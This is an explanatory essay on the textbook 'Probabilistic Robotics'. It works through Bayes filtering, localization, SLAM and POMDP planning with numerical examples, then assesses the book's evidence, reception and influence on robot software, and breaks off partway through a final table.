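# "Probabilistic Robotics" by Sebastian Thrun, Wolfram Burgard and Dieter Fox

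## The book and its argument about uncertainty

*Probabilistic Robotics* (MIT Press, 2005) is a textbook by Sebastian Thrun, Wolfram Burgard and Dieter Fox about programming robots that cannot be certain where they are or what surrounds them. They propose that a robot should hold a probability distribution over what may be true, instead of a single best guess, and should use the whole distribution to choose its actions. They mention cargo-handling machines, museum guides and nursing robots that already worked this way.

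Thrun, Burgard and Fox were all associate professors when the book came out. Thrun directed the AI lab at Stanford University, Burgard headed a lab for autonomous systems at the University of Freiburg, and Fox directed a robotics lab at the University of Washington, according to the book's website. They had come together in Bonn in the research group of the computer scientist Armin Cremers, and they thank him for this in their acknowledgments. Burgard was a research scientist in Bonn from 1991 to 1999, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). Cremers, Thrun and Joachim Buhmann founded a robotics project there in January 1994, according to the University of Bonn's *RHINO* page. *The Mobile Robot RHINO* (Buhmann, Burgard and colleagues, 1995) describes the project's robot, which worked out its position by continuously analysing sonar data. The paper's eight authors also included Cremers,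 Fox and Thrun.

Thrun, Burgard and Fox began writing the book in 1999 and hoped to finish within a few months. It took them five years, and by their own account almost nothing of the first draft survived. Part one sets out the mathematics and the models of motion and sensing, and part two applies them to localization, which means estimating where a robot is on a map it already has. Part three covers map building, and part four covers planning, control and exploration.

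### A distribution instead of a best guess

*Probabilistic Robotics* opens with five sources of uncertainty. The environment changes unpredictably, especially where there are people. Sensors have limited range and resolution, their readings contain noise, and a broken sensor can be very hard to detect. Motors respond imprecisely, wear out and fail, far more so in cheap mobile robots than in the heavy arms on an assembly line. The robot's internal models simplify the physical world. Finally, a robot has to respond in real time, so programmers use approximate algorithms that give up some accuracy for speed. Better cameras and motors would not remove the errors caused by models and approximations, which are part of the software. Thrun, Burgard and Fox complain that roboticists had often ignored model error.

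Engineers can design most of the uncertainty a robot faces out of an assembly line, but not out of a private home or another planet. There, the robot has to act even though its sensors and models leave it uncertain about its situation. *Probabilistic Robotics* argues that a robot is more robust in such places when it assigns probabilities to many guesses instead of relying on a single best guess.

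When a robot's sensor detects a door in a corridor with three identical doors, a program that keeps only one guess about the robot's position has to pick one of the three, and it will usually be wrong. A probability distribution gives all three equal weight and leaves a little weight elsewhere in case the sensor misfired. That small weight lets the other positions recover, because each update multiplies the old probability by the likelihood of the new reading, and a probability of zero would stay at zero whatever the reading. A robot that measures its own uncertainty can also act to reduce it, for instance by taking a longer route along recognizable walls.

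Thrun, Burgard and Fox grew more confident in this thesis over the years of writing. *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics* (Thrun, 2000) called it a "central conjecture" that the probabilistic approach scales better to complex real-world applications than approaches that ignore uncertainty. The book states flatly that probabilistic algorithms "outperform alternative techniques in many real-world applications". Chapter 1 supports this with illustrations rather than measured comparisons, so the case rests on experiments reported in later chapters and in the authors' research papers.

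*Probabilistic Robotics* contrasts its approach with two older schools of robot programming. Model-based planning emerged in the mid-1970s. Its practitioners assumed a full and accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, usually computed a single path through that model, and left small deviations to a low-level motion controller. This worked where engineers could remove or sense nearly all the uncertainty. Behavior-based robotics followed in the mid-1980s. Its researchers rejected internal models and used current sensor readings to control the robot directly. Rodney Brooks's six-legged robot Genghis walked over rugged terrain using a fairly simple finite-state automaton, a program that switches among a fixed set of modes. Model-based planners of the day could not match this. But without a model, most behavior-based robots could handle only simple tasks, in which current sensor readings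 were enough to determine the right action.

Thrun and colleagues place their approach between model-based planning and behavior-based control. They keep the internal model of the first and the constant sensing of the second, assume that neither is good enough on its own to control a robot, and use statistics to combine them. Other roboticists had already built hybrids that put a model-based planner in a layer above behavior-based control, whereas a probabilistic program combines model and measurements in one calculation. Thrun and colleagues say this lets programmers use cruder models than model-based planning needed and less accurate sensors than many behavior-based systems needed.

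Thrun, Burgard and Fox concede two drawbacks of the probabilistic approach. A program that updates a whole distribution does more computation than one that updates a single guess. And since most robots operate in continuous space, exact distributions are usually intractable, so programmers have to approximate them. A bell curve sometimes fits closely, but in other cases it is too crude to be useful.

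In *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (1999), Fox, Burgard and Thrun divided an area of 30 by 30 metres into 15-centimetre squares and the robot's heading into 2-degree steps, which makes 7.2 million combinations of position and heading. The basic algorithm updates all of them after each sensor reading and each movement. Computers of the time were too slow for this, so the three wrote a version that updated only the more probable combinations, generally under 5% of the total once the robot had found its position.

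### The Bayes filter

Every algorithm in the book derives from one procedure, the Bayes filter. It needs four definitions.

The *state*, $x_t$ at time $t$, consists of the facts about the robot and its surroundings that matter for its task, such as its position or whether a door is open. The robot cannot observe the state directly. It has measurements $z_t$ from its sensors and controls $u_t$, the actions it carries out. (Counts of wheel revolutions come from a sensor, but the authors file them under controls, because they record the effect of an action.) The *belief* is the probability distribution over possible states, given all the measurements and actions so far:

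$$bel(x_t) = p(x_t \mid z_{1:t}, u_{1:t})$$

The *motion model*, $p(x_t \mid u_t, x_{t-1})$, gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the robot's action. The *measurement model*, $p(z_t \mid x_t)$, gives the probability of each sensor reading, given the state. This form is convenient for the programmer, who can place a sensor two metres from a wall and record its readings. The robot needs the reverse, the probability of each state given a reading, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate it.

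The filter has two steps. In the first, prediction, the program works out where the action may have left things:

$$\overline{bel}(x_t) = \int p(x_t \mid u_t, x_{t-1})\, bel(x_{t-1})\, dx_{t-1}$$

For each possible new state, the program goes through all the old states that could have led to it, multiplies the probability of each old state by the probability of the transition, and adds up the results. The bar marks a belief that does not yet include the latest measurement. The second step, correction, brings that measurement in:

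$$bel(x_t) = \eta\, p(z_t \mid x_t)\, \overline{bel}(x_t)$$

Here the program multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of getting the actual reading in that state. This gives more weight to states in which the reading is likely and less to the others. The products do not generally add up to 1, so the factor $\eta$ rescales them so that they do.

The procedure is recursive. It computes each new belief from the last belief, the newest action and the newest measurement, so the robot can discard older data. It also needs an initial belief, and a robot with no initial information assigns equal probability to every possible state. The exact filter works only for very simple problems, such as those with few possible states, and much of the book covers workable approximations. Particle filters, for example, represent the belief by many sampled guesses. The textbook *Principles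 of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still defines belief, prediction and correction in the same way and with the same symbols.

### Is the door open?

In the book's worked example, a robot with a camera stands in front of a door that is either open or closed. Only the robot can move the door, and it initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to each possibility. The camera gives a reading of "open" or "closed", which is correct with probability 0.6 when the door is open and 0.8 when it is closed. The robot can also push the door, which opens a closed door with probability 0.8 and leaves an open door open.

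At the first time step the robot does nothing and gets an "open" reading. Doing nothing changes nothing, so the prediction stays at 0.5 for each state. Correction multiplies by the camera's probabilities:

$$\text{open: } 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3 \qquad \text{closed: } 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

The two products add up to 0.4, so $\eta = 1/0.4 = 2.5$. The belief that the door is open becomes $2.5 \times 0.3 = 0.75$, which leaves 0.25 for closed.

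Next the robot pushes. The door can now be open because it was open before, or because the push opened it:

$$\text{open: } 1 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.95 \qquad \text{closed: } 0 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$$

Then comes a second "open" reading:

$$\text{open: } 0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.57 \qquad \text{closed: } 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$$

Dividing by the sum, 0.58, gives about 0.983 for open and 0.017 for closed.

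The pattern is easier to see in the odds that the door is open. An "open" reading is three times as probable from an open door as from a closed one, so it triples the odds. They go from 1:1 to 3:1 with the first reading, to 19:1 with the push, and to 57:1 with the second reading. The push raised the odds by a larger factor than either reading did, although *Probabilistic Robotics* notes that motion tends to reduce a robot's knowledge. Driving down a corridor adds a little error to the position estimate with every metre, whereas a push makes the door likely to be open, whatever its state was before. If the second reading had been "closed", the belief in an open door would have dropped from 0.95 to about 0.90.

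Thrun and colleagues then warn against treating 0.983 as certainty, and ask the reader to imagine an aircraft on autopilot with that probability of not crashing. A robot can't account for such a risk if it keeps only the argmax, the single most probable answer. The argmax is "open" at both 0.75 and 0.983, so the robot has no ground for acting differently in the two cases. With the full distribution, it can weigh the 1 in 58 chance that the door is closed against the consequences of hitting it. If driving into the door would be more than 58 times as bad as taking another look that settled the question, the robot should look again.

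### The Markov assumption

The camera's two readings could each triple the odds only because the filter treats them as separate pieces of evidence. That treatment rests on the Markov assumption: given the current state, past data are irrelevant to predicting the future. The derivation of the filter uses it twice, once for each step:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, z_{1:t-1}, u_{1:t}) = p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, u_t)$$

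$$p(z_t \mid x_t, z_{1:t-1}, u_{1:t}) = p(z_t \mid x_t)$$

Whether the Markov assumption holds depends on what the programmer includes in the state. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, gives the example of a vehicle on a flat surface, whose position, heading and steering angle together determine how it will move. Position and steering angle alone do not, so Li concludes that they don't count as a state. The Markov assumption would fail without the heading, because the vehicle's earlier positions would help to predict the next one by showing which way it was travelling.

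No real robot has a complete state. By Thrun and colleagues' definition, a complete state would have to include the contents of the robot's memory and even of the brains of people nearby. They list four common violations of the assumption that the state is complete: people or objects that move but are left out of the state, errors in the motion or measurement model, approximations of the belief, and software variables, such as a target location, that influence a whole series of commands. They report that Bayes filters are surprisingly robust to such violations in practice, and advise choosing the state so that whatever it omits has nearly random effects.

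The effects cause problems when they are not random. Suppose the robot at the door takes five pictures, and whatever misleads the camera in one misleads it in all five. The five pictures then provide only as much evidence as one, so after five "open" readings the robot's belief that the door is open should be 0.75. The filter treats the pictures as independent, multiplies the odds by three five times, and reaches 243:1, a belief of 0.996, which makes the robot overconfident.

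*Probabilistic Robotics* gives the example of a crowd of people who happen to line up like a wall. Each sensor reading raises the robot's belief that it is beside a real wall, and after enough readings it becomes confident in this false belief. Independent noise could produce the same series of readings, but this is extremely unlikely.

Thrun, Burgard and Fox met this problem in practice with their robot Rhino, which guided visitors through the Deutsches Museum in Bonn. Fox and colleagues replayed 4.8 hours of its data from peak visiting times, when people corrupted more than half of the laser readings for long stretches. They counted the position as lost if the estimate was off by more than 45 centimetres for at least 20 seconds. The plain method lost the robot 26.8% of the time, against 1.6% in data from a nearly empty museum. They then tried two filters for suspect readings. An "entropy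 filter" kept only the readings that confirmed the current belief. A "distance filter" discarded readings that were almost certainly shorter than the map predicted, since a visitor in front of a wall shortens the measured distance. Both filters reduced the failures in the crowd to about 1%. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the reference path was an average of the program's own estimates over repeated runs, checked by eye, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

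In a further test, Fox and colleagues altered the data so that the robot seemed to jump to another pose without any signal to the program. On the busy recording, the robot was then lost 72.8% of the time with the entropy filter, 39.5% with no filter and 7.8% with the distance filter. The entropy filter had discarded the readings that could have exposed the mistake. The distance filter still accepted surprisingly long readings, which people do not cause. Thrun and colleagues caution that other data, such as camera images, may lack this asymmetry, in which case a robot that rejects every surprising reading may never recover.

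The more principled remedy is to put the missing cause into the state. An exercise in chapter 2 shows how. A range sensor measures distances spread evenly between 0 and 3 metres, but with probability 0.01 it is faulty, and a faulty sensor always returns less than 1 metre. If the state includes whether the sensor is faulty, a run of short readings counts as evidence of a fault. A working sensor produces each short reading with probability 1/3, so after $N$ of them in a row

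$$p(\text{faulty}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times (1/3)^N}$$

This is about 0.03 after one reading, 0.71 after five and 0.998 after ten. The robot becomes less confident in its sensor instead of more confident that there is an obstacle. In a museum crowd, though, this remedy would require the program to track every visitor, and Fox and colleagues rejected it because the computation grows exponentially with the number of dependent variables. A fuller state makes the Markov assumption more accurate but slows the filter, so the assumption is closely tied to the computational demands that the authors concede at the start.

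Programmers usually settle for a simpler method. Neighbouring beams of a laser scanner often share their errors, and Thrun and colleagues warn that this can make a robot overconfident. They suggest using only a few beams, say 8 out of 360, or weakening each one by raising its probability to a power $\alpha$ below 1. For the five identical pictures, $\alpha = 1/5$ brings the belief back to exactly 0.75. With a real sensor, nobody knows the right exponent. Thrun and colleagues advise collecting reference data and tuning the algorithm until the overall result is satisfactory. Such tuning can produce a robot that finds its way, but it does not guarantee calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. A belief of 0.983 from a tuned filter may not be right 98.3% of the time.

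## Locating a robot, mapping a building and planning a route

### Localization

Thrun and colleagues introduce localization with the example of a corridor that has three identical doors. A simplified version, small enough to work out by hand, uses a circular corridor of ten cells with doors at cells 2, 3 and 7. The robot's sensor reports a door with probability 0.8 at a door and 0.1 elsewhere. The robot has a map of the corridor but no information about its starting position, so each cell starts with probability 1/10.

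The sensor reports a door. After the Bayes filter's correction step, each door cell has probability 8/31, about 26%, and each of the other seven has 1/31, about 3%. The robot then moves exactly one cell forward. The probabilities move with it, so the three peaks are now at cells 3, 4 and 8. Then the sensor reports a door again:

| Cells | Belief in each after the move | Probability of a "door" reading | New belief in each |
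|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/31 | 0.8 | 64/101 (63%) |
| 4, 8 | 8/31 | 0.1 | 8/101 (8%) |
| 2, 7 | 1/31 | 0.8 | 8/101 (8%) |
| 1, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 1/31 | 0.1 | 1/101 (1%) |

Cell 3 is the only door cell one step after another door, so only it fits both readings. Cells 2, 4, 7 and 8 each require one false reading, and the other five require two. If the robot took another step and read "no door", the highest probability, by then at cell 4, would rise only to about 69%, because most of the corridor has no doors.

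With ten cells, a program can update every probability exactly. For the millions of combinations in a real building, a particle filter substitutes a limited number of guesses, called particles. When roboticists use a particle filter for localization, they call it Monte Carlo localization. Each particle is one possible position and heading, and the program repeats three steps:

1. **Move.** It shifts every particle according to the robot's action, with a random error drawn from the motion model.
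2. **Weight.** It gives each particle a weight equal to the probability of the actual sensor reading at that particle's position.
3. **Resample.** It draws a new set of the same size at random from the old one. A particle's chance of selection is proportional to its weight, and the program can select the same particle many times.

With 1,000 particles in the circular corridor, about 100 start in each cell. The first reading and resampling leave about 258 at each door, and the second round puts about 634 in cell 3. More particles give a closer approximation but take more computation. Thrun and colleagues report that a robot with sonar in an office of 54 by 18 metres still had four candidate positions when it reached one corner of the map. It found the right one after about 55 metres of driving. All the computation ran in real time on a cheap PC.

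Once the particles have gathered around one position, the method cannot recover if someone picks up the robot and puts it down elsewhere. Every particle is then in the wrong place and gets a low weight, but resampling only compares the particles with one another, so it keeps the least bad ones and never creates one near the true position. The same failure can happen even if nobody moves the robot, when resampling discards all the correct particles by chance. This is most likely when the particles are few and widely spread.

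The repair is to add some particles at random positions. This amounts to putting a small probability of kidnapping into the motion model. To decide how many to add, the program keeps two running averages of the particle weights, a slow one and a fast one, and makes each new particle a random one with probability

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{w_{\text{fast}}}{w_{\text{slow}}}\right)$$

If the slow average is 0.6 and the fast one drops to 0.15, about three quarters of the new particles are random. Thrun and colleagues show this with a legged robot on a soccer field after a referee had moved it. The first sighting of a marker from the new position had no effect, because the averaging guards against reacting to a single noisy reading. After several more sightings, the program added random particles and the robot found its position again. In tests on data from a crowded museum, adding random particles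 reduced the share of time the robot was lost, and drawing some particles from the latest sensor reading reduced it more.

Particle filters can also fail when a sensor is too accurate. With a noise-free sensor, only particles in exactly the right place would get any weight, and random sampling would almost never put one there. The usual fix is to assume more sensor noise in the filter than there really is. This helps the robot locate itself, but it is another reason not to treat the filter's probabilities as calibrated.

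Two museum tour-guide robots provided the best-known field evidence for probabilistic localization. One of them, Rhino, guided visitors in Bonn for six days in 1997, using the grid method rather than particles. Its sensors could not reliably detect the glass cases that held many exhibits, so it had to avoid them by knowing its position on a map. *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999) reports about 47 hours of operation and 18.6 kilometres of travel. Rhino met all but six of 2,400 tour requests, and five of those six came during scheduled battery changes. It had six collisions, all at low speed and without damage. One happened because the localization software was not accurate enough, and the others were caused by hardware failures and obstacles missing from the map. Some visitors tried to confuse the robot by lining up like a wall,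 but they did not succeed.

The tour-guide robot Minerva spent two weeks in the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History in 1998. *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva* (Thrun, Beetz and colleagues, 2000) reports that Minerva covered more than 44 kilometres at up to 1.63 metres per second. *Coastal Navigation* (Roy, Burgard and colleagues, 1998) estimates that Minerva encountered about 50,000 people.

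These trials show that the complete systems could work among crowds for days, at least with their developers at hand. Rhino's team, for example, corrected the map when they found something missing. The trials can't show that probabilities were the reason for the success, because no robot with conventional software did the same job for comparison. Burgard and colleagues credit Rhino's robustness largely to methods that don't rely only on the latest sensor readings. That is plausible, but a conventional planner with a good map wouldn't rely only on them either. Fox and colleagues ran several versions of localization on the same recordings from Rhino, which provides stronger evidence on a narrower question.

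### Mapping

Rhino's developers gave it a hand-made map to start from. A robot without a map has to build one while estimating its own position on it, a problem called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM).

Mapping a building while estimating the robot's position is difficult because errors in each cause errors in the other. A robot measures where a landmark is relative to itself, so if its position estimate is half a metre off, it puts the landmark half a metre off too. When it later uses that landmark to check its position, the wrong estimate appears correct. Errors in heading are worse because the position error they cause grows with distance. A one-degree error puts the robot almost 90 centimetres to one side after 50 metres of straight driving. In one recording that Thrun and colleagues show, the heading calculated from wheel movements alone was about 50 degrees off after only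 40 metres. The robot often discovers the accumulated error only when it returns to a place it has already mapped, and it then has to correct the whole loop, not just its current position.

Thrun and colleagues devote a chapter each to two very different solutions, FastSLAM and GraphSLAM. FastSLAM is a particle filter in which each particle is a guess about the robot's entire path. It exploits the fact that landmark errors are linked only through the path. If the path were known, measuring one landmark would tell the robot nothing about another. The joint distribution over the path $x_{1:t}$ and a map $m$ of $N$ landmarks therefore splits into separate factors:

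$$p(x_{1:t}, m \mid z_{1:t}, u_{1:t}) = p(x_{1:t} \mid z_{1:t}, u_{1:t}) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(m_n \mid x_{1:t}, z_{1:t})$$

Each particle has a separate two-dimensional bell curve for each landmark's position, calculated as if the particle's path were correct. With 100 particles and 1,000 landmarks, there are 100,000 of these estimates, but sighting a landmark changes only one per particle. The older approach used a single bell curve over the robot's pose (its position and heading) and all the landmarks. For 1,000 landmarks, this requires a table of about four million entries, and a single sighting can change all of them.

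FastSLAM can also keep several interpretations of the same data. If the robot cannot tell which of two doors it is looking at, some particles can represent one door and some the other until later readings show which is right. A simple implementation copies whole maps when it resamples, so its running time grows with the number of particles times the number of landmarks. Letting particles share the unchanged parts of their maps reduces this. Long loops are a harder problem, because each round of resampling discards some paths, and after many rounds the surviving particles may all share the same early path. If that path is wrong, no particle is left that could close the loop correctly.

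GraphSLAM keeps all the data and treats every pose and every landmark as an unknown in one large least-squares problem. Each wheel measurement links two successive poses, and each sighting links a pose to a landmark. If the errors follow bell curves, the most probable path and map are those that minimize

$$J = \sum_i \frac{(\text{measured}_i - \text{predicted}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of measurement $i$. Suppose a robot sees a pillar 12 metres ahead, drives forward 10 metres by its wheel counts, and then sees the pillar 1.4 metres ahead. The numbers disagree by 0.6 metres. If all three measurements are equally reliable, least squares adjusts each by 0.2 metres, so the robot has driven 10.2 metres and the pillar is 11.8 metres from the start. If the wheel counts have twice the standard deviation of the sightings, they take 0.4 metres of the correction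 and the sightings take 0.1 each.

On a whole building, GraphSLAM uses the same calculation to spread the error found when the robot returns to a mapped place back over the entire path. FastSLAM can do this only by choosing among the paths it still has. But GraphSLAM has to store the whole path, so the problem grows for as long as the robot drives. The version in the book solves it after the robot has collected the data. The calculation remains feasible because each measurement involves only a couple of unknowns, so most coefficients in the resulting equations are zero. Real measurements involve angles, so the program has to approximate the equations with linear ones and repeat the calculation. It can settle on a wrong map if its starting guess is bad, and mistaking one door for another can distort the whole map.

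GraphSLAM fits the book's thesis less neatly than FastSLAM does, though much of the later mapping work is closer to GraphSLAM. Its main output is the single most likely path and map. The least-squares problem also gives a bell curve around that answer, which describes small errors well but does not represent a second, quite different map that fits the data almost equally well.

### Planning

Even with a good map, a robot can fail if it plans as though it knew its state exactly. Thrun and colleagues illustrate this with a building in which a short, narrow corridor and two longer, wider ones lead to the goal. The narrow corridor is best if the robot moves exactly as commanded, but if its steering is imprecise, it may hit a wall there, so a wider corridor is the better choice. A Markov decision process (MDP) can handle this case. It allows for random errors in motion but assumes that the sensors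 reveal the state at every step. Its solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state the robot might end up in.

Suppose the robot knows where it starts but not which way it is facing, and has no sensor that can recognize the goal. The building is nearly symmetrical, and only its far ends look different. If the robot drives straight to where the goal ought to be, it has a 50% chance of ending up at the mirror-image location. The best plan is to visit a corner first to find out which way it is facing, and then go to the goal. A planner cannot find this detour by working out the best plan for each heading and averaging the results, because a robot that knew its heading would have no reason to visit the corner.

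A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, solves this by planning over beliefs instead of states. The value of a belief $b$ with $T$ steps left is

$$V_T(b) = \gamma \max_u \left[ r(b,u) + \sum_z p(z \mid u, b)\, V_{T-1}(b') \right]$$

Here $r(b,u)$ is the expected immediate payoff of action $u$, and $\gamma$ is a factor of at most 1 that discounts later payoffs. For each action, the program uses the Bayes filter to compute the belief $b'$ that each possible reading $z$ would produce, then averages the values of those beliefs. An action that only gathers information can therefore be the best one if the information may lead to a better choice later.

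An exercise in the book adds payoffs to the example of the robot at the door. Driving on earns 10 if the door is open and −100 if it is closed, and another look costs 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the robot can no longer push the door, may look only once more, and can give up at no cost. When its belief that the door is open is 0.90, driving on is worth −1 on average:

$$10 \times 0.90 - 100 \times 0.10 = -1$$

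Looking first is worth 2.4, because the robot can drive on after an "open" reading and give up after a "closed" one. At a belief of 0.95, driving on is worth 4.5 and looking first is worth 3.7, so the robot should drive on without looking.

Exact solutions quickly become impractical. For a finite planning horizon, the value of a belief is the maximum of a set of linear functions, and each additional step combines the functions from the previous step in every possible way. Thrun and colleagues give an example with two states, three actions and two possible readings. Planning 20 steps ahead produces $10^{547{,}864}$ functions if the program keeps them all. Only 13 of them matter, and discarding the rest early makes the problem manageable. Planning for a robot in a building is much harder, because the belief has about as many dimensions as there are states, and there may be millions of states.

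Programmers therefore approximate. The cheapest method in the book, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. It is about as fast as an MDP, but on its own it gives the robot no reason to visit the corner. Coastal navigation keeps a little more of the belief. The name comes from ships that stayed near the coast so as not to lose track of their position. Its planner describes a belief by the most probable state and one additional number, the entropy

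$$H_b = -\int b(x) \log b(x)\, dx$$

which is low when the belief concentrates on one place and high when it is spread out. In the ten-cell corridor, where a sum replaces the integral, the entropy falls from 3.3 bits at the start to 2.6 after the first door and 1.9 after the second. The planner thus keeps the argmax and adds a measure of how far to trust it. Crossing an open hall raises the entropy, because the walls are out of sensor range, and driving along a wall lowers it.

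Minerva used an early version of this method in the Smithsonian. Roy and colleagues simulated laser readings across the museum and computed how well the robot could locate itself at each point. They gave less weight to long laser beams, which visitors were more likely to block. The calculation took three hours on a PC of the time, and the planner then used the result to choose paths. In their example, the conventional planner sends the robot across the open space, while the coastal planner sends it along the wall.

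The comparison in the book comes from a later version in *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots*, in which Roy and Thrun made entropy part of the state. They compared it with a conventional shortest-path planner while varying the range of the robot's laser up to about five metres. The coastal planner brought the robot to its goal with lower entropy, and its advantage was largest when the laser had a short range. The difference disappeared with long-range sensors, as one would expect, because the robot can see a wall from almost anywhere.

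Thrun and colleagues conclude from this graph that the coastal planner has "significantly higher chances of success". But the graph shows the robot's uncertainty at the goal, not how often it arrived. Low entropy is good evidence of arrival only if the robot's belief is calibrated, since an overconfident robot can have low entropy in the wrong place. The graph also leaves out the extra distance the detour adds. The result does support the more modest claim that a planner can reduce the robot's uncertainty by taking it into account when planning a route.

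Roy and Thrun's planner also assumes that the belief has a single peak, although they acknowledge that moving robots quite often have beliefs with several. A robot whose belief is split between two corridors may have the same entropy as one with a vague belief centred on a single corridor, but it may need to act quite differently to find out where it is. Monte Carlo POMDPs avoid this assumption by planning with whole sets of particles. Thrun and colleagues tested one on a robot that had to search for an object, drive up to it and grasp it. After about two hours of computation, it succeeded in roughly 80% of simulated attempts. They attribute most of the failures to poor positioning for the grasp, caused partly by the method's many approximations.

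## Reception and standing as a textbook

The first reviewers praised the book as a teaching text. An unsigned August 2006 review in the journal *Kybernetes*, titled *Probalistic Robotics* [sic], recommended it for its practitioner's viewpoint, many pseudocode algorithms and exercises. The reviewer found no fault with it and asked only whether such a new field had developed enough to justify a textbook.

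William G. Wong, an editor at the trade magazine *Electronic Design*, was more reserved. He called the book "definitely not light reading", warned that readers needed a good background in probability, and thought it could fill two graduate semesters. He noticed only one gap, visual object recognition. He also saw "no guarantee" that probability would suit every part of robotics, though it looked very applicable at the time. Parsons (2006) reviewed the book for *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, so publications in artificial intelligence, cybernetics and electronics all covered it.

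The warmest praise for the book comes from the publisher's endorsements, which the bookseller Fishpond reprints. Raja Chatila, of the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, wrote that a robot is "an uncertainty machine" and called the book an essential reference. Gaurav Sukhatme of the University of Southern California called it a "tour de force". Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these show only that established roboticists were willing to recommend it.

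### Use in teaching and software

Thrun, Burgard and Fox provide lecture slides, all the figures and a list of errata on the book's website, where they also announce a Japanese edition. The bookseller Tenlong lists a simplified Chinese translation. The translations show that publishers expected readers abroad, but not how many people study from the book today. The 2026 textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* uses the same symbols for the Bayes filter as *Probabilistic Robotics*, which is better evidence that the older book's way of presenting the subject is still in use.

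Robot software provides the most concrete evidence of the book's standing. ROS, a widely used open-source collection of such software, has a standard package called amcl for localization on a flat map. The amcl documentation refers users to *Probabilistic Robotics* for details and lists five algorithms taken from the book: a motion model based on wheel movements, two measurement models for laser scanners, a version of Monte Carlo localization that adds random particles, and a method that uses fewer particles once they have gathered in one place. Nav2, the navigation software for the current generation of ROS, includes a version of amcl.

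The developers left one of these algorithms off by default by setting both rates for the slow and fast averages, which determine how many random particles to add, to zero. Unless the user changes these rates, a robot has no automatic way to recover after someone carries it to another room. The package shows that robots in use today run the book's methods, but mainly for one kind of problem, locating a wheeled robot on a map of a building with a laser scanner.

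Burgard received the IEEE Technical Field Award for Robotics and Automation in 2022 and the Pioneer in Robotics and Automation Award in May 2025, both for his research. The second honours his contributions to probabilistic state estimation, perception and machine learning, according to the University of Technology Nuremberg, where he has worked since 2022.

### Stanley in the desert

The book's approach had a public test within weeks of publication. On 8 October 2005, Thrun's team at Stanford won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles organized by the US military's research agency. The team's car, a converted Volkswagen named Stanley, covered about 212 kilometres in just under seven hours.

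Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues described the car in *Stanley: The Robot that Won the DARPA Grand Challenge* (2006). Laser scanners on its roof measured the ground ahead, and the software detected obstacles by looking for pairs of nearby points whose heights differed by more than a threshold of about 15 centimetres. The two points often came from scans made at slightly different times. If the estimate of the car's tilt drifted by half a degree between scans, a point 20 metres away appeared to move up or down by about 17 centimetres, enough for the software to detect an obstacle on flat ground.

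The team therefore modelled how the error in the car's estimated pose grew with the time between scans. The software reported an obstacle only if the height difference was likely enough to be real, given that error. To set the parameters, a person drove the car, and the team labelled the ground it had driven over as free of obstacles. The probabilistic test cut the rate of false obstacles from roughly one in eight to roughly one in 50,000.

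This comparison isolates the effect of using probabilities much better than the museum trials did, although part of the improvement may come from the tuning. The race result is weaker evidence, because the teams differed in many other ways, and Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm finished only about 11 minutes behind. Stanley also tested only part of the book's argument. Its perception software calculated with probabilities but then labelled each patch of ground as drivable, occupied or unknown, and the car steered by those labels instead of planning over beliefs, as a POMDP does.

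### From filtering to optimization

The book is most visibly dated on map building. For years the standard method was the extended Kalman filter, which represents the robot's pose and all the landmarks with a single bell curve. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann showed in 2001 that this method can become inconsistent, meaning that its real errors are larger than its stated uncertainty allows.

Their example is a robot that stands still and repeatedly observes a landmark. Each sighting gives the landmark's position relative to the robot, which doesn't show which way the robot is facing on the map, so the uncertainty about its heading should stay the same. In the extended Kalman filter, it shrinks. The filter approximates the curved relationship between angles and positions with a straight line at its current estimate. Noise moves that estimate a little after each sighting, so the next line has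 a slightly different slope. The filter counts the mismatch between the slopes as information about the heading, which wrongly reduces the uncertainty. It can't redo the calculation because it has already discarded the old poses.

GraphSLAM and related methods keep the robot's old poses, so they can recalculate every approximation whenever the estimate improves. Keeping the poses also saves computation. When a filter drops a pose, all the landmarks the robot saw from there become directly linked to one another, which makes coefficients nonzero that would stay at zero in GraphSLAM.

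In *Visual SLAM: Why Filter?* (2012), Hauke Strasdat, J. M. M. Montiel and Andrew Davison compared two methods for robots that map with a camera, a filter and an optimizer that kept only selected images. Tracking more landmarks in each image improved accuracy considerably, while using more images helped little. This favours the optimizer, because its computation grows in proportion to the number of landmarks, whereas the filter's grows with the cube of that number. They concluded that optimization gives more accuracy for the same computing time, although in a 2010 version of the study they still saw a possible use for filters on very limited hardware.

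Their result concerns cameras, which supply hundreds of landmarks per image, but laser mapping has also shifted from filtering to optimization. GMapping, an early standard mapping package in ROS, used a particle filter that Burgard helped develop. SLAM Toolbox, the package commonly used with Nav2, optimizes a graph of poses. The recent *SLAM Handbook*, edited by Luca Carlone and colleagues, also begins with factor graphs, which generalize the network of poses and measurements in GraphSLAM. Newer solvers such as iSAM2, by Michael Kaess and colleagues (2012), update only the affected part of the graph after each measurement, so they can run while the robot drives, unlike the version of GraphSLAM in the book.

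Least-squares mapping still uses a probabilistic model. If the errors follow a bell curve, each squared term in the sum is the negative logarithm of a probability, apart from constants, so minimizing the sum gives the most probable map. Least squares is also one of the book's own methods, and the field moved towards it from another method in the book.

But a most probable map is still an argmax, and the earlier example of the pillar shows how much it leaves out. With three equally reliable measurements, the best estimate of the distance driven was 10.2 metres. The size of the assumed error makes no difference to this estimate, but it makes a large difference to the uncertainty:

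| Assumed error of each measurement | Best estimate of distance driven | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10.2 m | 8 cm |
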